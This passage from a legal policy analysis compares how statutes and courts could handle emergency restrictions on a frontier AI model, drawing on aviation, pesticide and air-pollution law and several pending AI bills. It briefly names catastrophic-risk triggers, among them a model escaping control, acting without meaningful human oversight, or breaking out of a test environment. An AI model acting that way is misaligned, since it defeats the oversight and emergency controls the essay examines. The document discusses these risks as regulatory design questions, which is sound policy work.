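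D would have a better claim to urgency if the Commission restricted M's sale. A start-up with no other product and no wealthy parent company might prove that it could not survive until judgment, but a large developer that lost $2 billion and kept selling its other models probably could not prove that.

Even the start-up would then have to win on the balance of interests. The Commission could make a stronger argument for keeping restrictions on M than it could against Amazon, whose database involved no risk of mass casualties. D should offer to keep evaluating M and reporting incidents during the case, and ask the court to suspend only the restriction that threatens D's survival.

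The comparison with Amazon is weakest if the Commission designates a model below the computing threshold. Bay Larsen deferred to a legislature that had decided which platforms were large enough to be risky. A finding that M is as capable as models above the threshold would be the Commission's own technical judgment, and D could challenge it without asking the court to overrule the legislature. That would make it easier for D to show a plausible case, but it would not make D's loss of revenue any more urgent.

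## How a statute could set the rules in advance

Congress could decide before any dispute whether M stays off the market during review, who has to prove what, and how long each step may take. It has already set such rules for aircraft, pesticides and air pollution, and they differ in each case. Without them, an agency that sees a danger has to improvise. LawAI, a legal research group, criticizes the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models as improvised and says the company got no due process.

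### Aircraft certificates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, airlines and aircraft designs. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, it can suspend or revoke a certificate if safety requires it, but it must normally give its reasons and hear the holder first. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, and filing the appeal stays the order. The FAA has to prove its case, and its findings of fact do not bind the Board.

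The FAA can prevent the automatic stay by telling the Board that safety requires the order to take effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review the claim of an emergency, and the Board has five days to answer. In that review, the Board's judges have traditionally assumed that the FAA's allegations are true and asked only whether waiting would then be dangerous. The Board must decide the full appeal within 60 days. If the holder loses, it can go to a court of appeals, which may stay the order for good cause.

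Under these rules, D could keep selling M while it appealed an ordinary order. An emergency order would keep M off the market for about two months, which would cost D roughly $1 billion.

In June 1979, twelve days after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, the FAA used its emergency power to suspend the certificate for the entire aircraft design. American DC-10s stayed on the ground for more than five weeks. Investigators later blamed the crash mainly on damage from an airline's maintenance method, though they also criticized the design. A ban on M would similarly stop a whole product because of doubts about how it was built, but the agency might have only test results as evidence.

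The automatic stay works for aviation because the FAA can still ground a pilot or an aircraft after it wins the appeal. But if D published M's weights on the day it appealed, the agency would gain nothing by winning.

### Pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can take years to cancel a pesticide's registration. Under 7 U.S.C. 136d(c), it can suspend the registration in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard." This usually means that continued use would probably cause unreasonable harm before the cancellation case ends. The EPA has to consider the pesticide's benefits as well as its dangers.

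The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within five more days unless both sides agree to wait. The EPA presents its evidence first, but the manufacturer has to persuade the agency that the product should stay on sale. After the hearing, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend a decision and the EPA's administrator has seven to make it. Sales can continue until the administrator decides.

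Congress set no limit on the length of the hearing itself. The EPA took two months to suspend the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin in 1974 and nearly five months to suspend most uses of heptachlor and chlordane in 1975. If a hearing on M took five months, D might replace M before the agency could stop sales of M.

In an emergency, the EPA can suspend a pesticide before holding a hearing. The manufacturer can immediately challenge the order in a district court, but suing does not pause it. The judge may stay the order only if the EPA acted arbitrarily, abused its discretion or failed to follow the required procedure, so lost sales are not grounds for a stay. In 1979 Dow Chemical challenged the emergency suspension of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. The judge refused a stay, though he said he would not have ordered the suspension on the same evidence.

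The EPA has rarely used this power. In August 2024 it issued its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, against the weedkiller DCPA, because of the danger to unborn babies.

### Laws that send the agency to court

The Consumer Product Safety Commission must sue to seize an "imminently hazardous" product. The Commission has to prove the danger, and the product can stay on sale until a judge acts. Under *Starbucks*, an AI agency with the same power would have to meet the ordinary four-part test unless Congress clearly set a different one.

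An agency can sometimes get a court order within hours. During a severe smog in Birmingham, Alabama, in November 1971, the EPA persuaded a federal judge in the middle of the night to order 23 companies to cut their emissions. At the time, the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA issue such an order itself.

Congress later added that power but limited how long the EPA can use it alone. If a lawsuit would not protect people quickly enough, the EPA can issue an order that lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues before the order expires, the order lasts 14 more days, and after that only the court can extend it. In May 2021 the EPA closed the Limetree Bay refinery in the U.S. Virgin Islands, which had sprayed droplets of oil over nearby homes. It sued in July, just before the 60 days ended.

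| Type of order | Does the restriction apply during the challenge? | Who has to prove the case | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certificate, ordinary | No | FAA | The public |
| Aircraft certificate, emergency | Yes, for up to 60 days before the Board rules | FAA | The certificate holder |
| Pesticide, ordinary suspension | No, until the agency's hearing ends | The manufacturer, after the EPA presents its evidence | The public |
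| Pesticide, emergency suspension | Yes, unless a court stays it | In court, the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Hazardous consumer product | No, until a court acts | The Commission | The public |
| Air pollution emergency | Yes, for up to 60 days, or 74 if the EPA sues | The EPA, once it sues | The company at first |

### Court review in the three federal bills

The three federal proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare who would test the models and who could stop a release under each. They don't compare what a developer could ask a court to do, which the original FRONTIER bill sets out in detail.

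Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote that version, which Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan is now revising it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary of her update on November 19 and said the full text would follow, so the provisions described here may change.

Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." That would cover D's use of M to build M's successor, which a ban on release alone would miss. But a finding that M can automate AI research would not be enough. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion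 in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to that risk in one of three ways: by helping with certain weapons, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending," so D and the agency could still disagree about how soon the danger must arrive.

The process has two stages. If the Secretary acted against M, it would run as follows:

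1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. D gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. D has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or a week after the hearing decision if that is sooner. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
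4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it on new findings.

D would benefit from requesting the hearing on the first day, because the provisional order would then expire about a week earlier. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show D all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Section 8 of the bill, which contains these powers, does not define that phrase. Federal procurement rules use it for temporary suspensions of contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard would be easy to meet if the Secretary applied it here. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, whereas a pilot appeals to a board that the FAA does not control. Section 8 has no procedure for showing D classified evidence.

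No court could suspend the provisional order, except on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. D could therefore lose 45 days of sales, worth nearly $750 million, before a judge considered whether the testers had made a mistake. The exception might not cover a claim that the Secretary was punishing D for criticizing the government either. Under such a statute, Anthropic might not have been able to win an injunction 17 days after asking for one, though courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims.

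D could challenge the final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days and expedite the case. Suing would not suspend the order. The judge could stay it "only if the court determines" that it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

That is a stricter test than *Nken*. A judge who thought D would probably win, but had not finished studying the record, might have no power to grant a stay. Once the judge had reached a firm conclusion, D would need a final judgment more than a stay. Courts might accept a preliminary determination instead, so the drafters should say which kind they mean. The clause does not mention D's losses, but the word "may" would let a judge leave even an unlawful order in force because of the danger.

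Section 8 does not set a deadline for the court's ruling or a test for staying that ruling pending appeal. Ordinary law would supply the test, so if D won, the government could still seek a stay under the Nken factors.

The bill's civil fine alone might not deter D, because it is capped at $10 million per violation per day and D expects to earn about $16 million a day from M. The bill also provides for up to ten years in prison for willful violations and requires a judge to order compliance without proof of irreparable harm.

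D would gain one important protection, because Section 8 would be the only way a federal official, including the President, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency that used export law for that purpose could not enforce its order, and D could sue immediately. The agency might try to avoid this rule by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a deadline for that approval or a rule on court review. A deadline would matter more to D than a power to grant stays, since suspending a refusal would not give D permission to release M. Congress could, for example, require the agency to decide within 60 days and treat M as approved if it missed the deadline. But an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through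 by failing to decide in time.

The SAFE AI Act is the bill that deals most directly with automated AI research. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. D might then have to challenge a limit on its rate of progress, which would be even harder for a judge to assess than M's test score.

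Its three sponsors announced an outline in November and, as Targeted News Service reported, released draft text on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise "due process" and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The announcement does not specify which court would review an emergency order, who would bear the burden of proof, or whether the court could grant a stay. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. Until then, a judge might have no official safety standard to compare with the agency's claims about M.

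All these emergency powers depend on somebody recognizing the emergency. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for company risk officers, makes this criticism of the federal proposals and of recommendations that California published on November 18. A more precise trigger would also make court review faster, because a judge can more easily check whether M broke out of a test environment than whether a catastrophe is "impending."

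### Anthropic's proposals

Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, the Commerce Department could block a model only after petitioning a federal court and showing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

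D could keep selling M until the government won. The government would also lose the deference that courts usually give an agency's technical predictions, so the judge would have to decide whether M scored 62 or 55 percent. That would be slow, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. This omission may matter less than he suggests, because the government would have to prove a catastrophic risk to win. But in a close case, a judge might infer that Congress meant courts to give more weight to the harm from a ban.

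Another critic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The company's dispute with the Department of War gives it a reason to worry. A rule requiring the government to go to court first would have exposed the Department's unsupported claim about tampering before the designation did any damage. The same rule would also protect a developer whose model really was dangerous for as long as the case lasted.

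Hashim also reports that the bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. Responding to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

Anthropic had taken a different position on state courts in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dated October 15, the day before Politico published the draft. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan. Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The order could stop the model's release, internal use or further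 development. OpenAI sent Newsom recommendations five days later that supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block models.

The letter and the draft bill are hard to reconcile because the bill, as written, would apparently have prevented California from adopting the letter's main proposal. Anthropic may have wanted states to have the power only until Congress acted. Under both documents, though, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

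### California's rule on stays

If California instead let an agency restrict M by its own order, section 1094.5(g) of the Code of Civil Procedure would already let a court suspend that order until judgment, unless the court was satisfied that a stay would be "against the public interest." The subsection does not mention irreparable harm or the developer's chance of winning.

This wording favors D more than the federal test does. D would not have to prove that each lost sale was irreparable, and a judge who was undecided about the public interest could still grant the stay. But a credible danger of mass casualties would be an obvious reason to refuse one.

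The next subsection, 1094.5(h), nearly reverses the rule for decisions that state agencies make after a formal hearing under California's Administrative Procedure Act. The court may then grant a stay only if it is satisfied that the public interest will not suffer and that the agency is unlikely to win. If the judge was unsure how dangerous M was, D would probably get no stay. California's legislature could therefore change the result in many cases just by requiring a formal hearing before the agency acts. This makes some sense, because D would already have had a chance to question the testers.

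Section 1094.5 applies only if the law requires a hearing and the agency takes evidence. If California let the agency restrict M without a hearing, D would have to use another procedure and would probably need a preliminary injunction. The section would not apply to Anthropic's plan either, since the restriction would come from a court.

Under the code, if D won in the trial court and the agency appealed, the restriction would stay suspended unless the appeals court ordered otherwise. If D lost while a stay was in effect and then appealed, the stay would continue for 20 days. The second rule would be dangerous for M, because D could publish the weights during those 20 days even though a judge had upheld the restriction.

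### Choosing among the options

An automatic stay protects a developer from a mistaken finding without requiring it to argue separately about harm. It also encourages the agency to prepare its case before it acts. But D could earn $2 billion by filing an appeal that it expected to lose. An exception for emergencies reduces that problem, but the agency may then call everything an emergency. Pilots complained that the FAA did this, and in 2000 Congress added the five-day review of the FAA's emergency claims. For AI, an automatic stay makes the most sense for duties whose effects are hard to reverse and that can be suspended without putting a dangerous model on the market, such as publishing technical details.

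A clause that forbids stays prevents a rushed judge from allowing an irreversible release, but it also leaves D without help if the agency tested the wrong version of M. The longer the ban on stays lasts, the more the agency gains from a weak finding. Congress could reduce this harm by forbidding stays only for the publication of weights, while letting courts permit supervised sales through D's own servers. If Congress wants a complete bar, as in FRONTIER's first stage, an independent board should at least review the emergency within a few days.

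A statute that sets a fixed deadline should also say what happens to the restriction on M if the court misses it. If the restriction expires, a slow court exposes the public to any danger M poses, and if it continues, D stays restricted for longer. Expiry would also give D a reason to delay, for example by handing over her test logs late, so the statute should pause the deadline during any delay that D causes. Short deadlines also make courts more likely to make mistakes.

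Congress could also tell judges how to compare the harms. It should list both the danger of leaving M on the market and the losses from blocking it, and say whether the danger counts even when the finding is procedurally unlawful. It could require D to make a stronger case to suspend a release ban than to suspend a reporting duty. A statutory test would be more predictable than the current mix of approaches, but judges might still lack evidence about how dangerous M is.

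Congress, unlike the agency, could address D's side of the comparison by promising to repay a developer's proven losses if a court finally held the restriction unlawful. If D had a 30 percent chance of winning, the expected cost to the government would be $600 million. That might make officials too cautious. It would also seem perverse to pay D in full because the agency skipped a procedural step in restricting a dangerous model. Capping the payments would reduce both problems. As a partial precedent, the pesticide law required the government to compensate manufacturers for certain losses when the EPA suspended and then cancelled a product, until Congress largely ended those payments in 1988.

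Congress could adapt the Clean Air Act's combination of an agency order and a court deadline for M. The agency could block M's release for 30 days on its own authority, but would have to give D the test logs within three days. To keep the ban after day 30, it would have to sue and show a judge that it was likely to win and that narrower restrictions would not be enough. The ban would end on day 60 unless the judge had extended it. D would lose at most about $1 billion before a judge ruled, and the agency would have a month to improve its evidence. This scheme would work badly if the agency needed more than 60 days to test M properly, so Congress would also have to give it enough staff and early access to new models.
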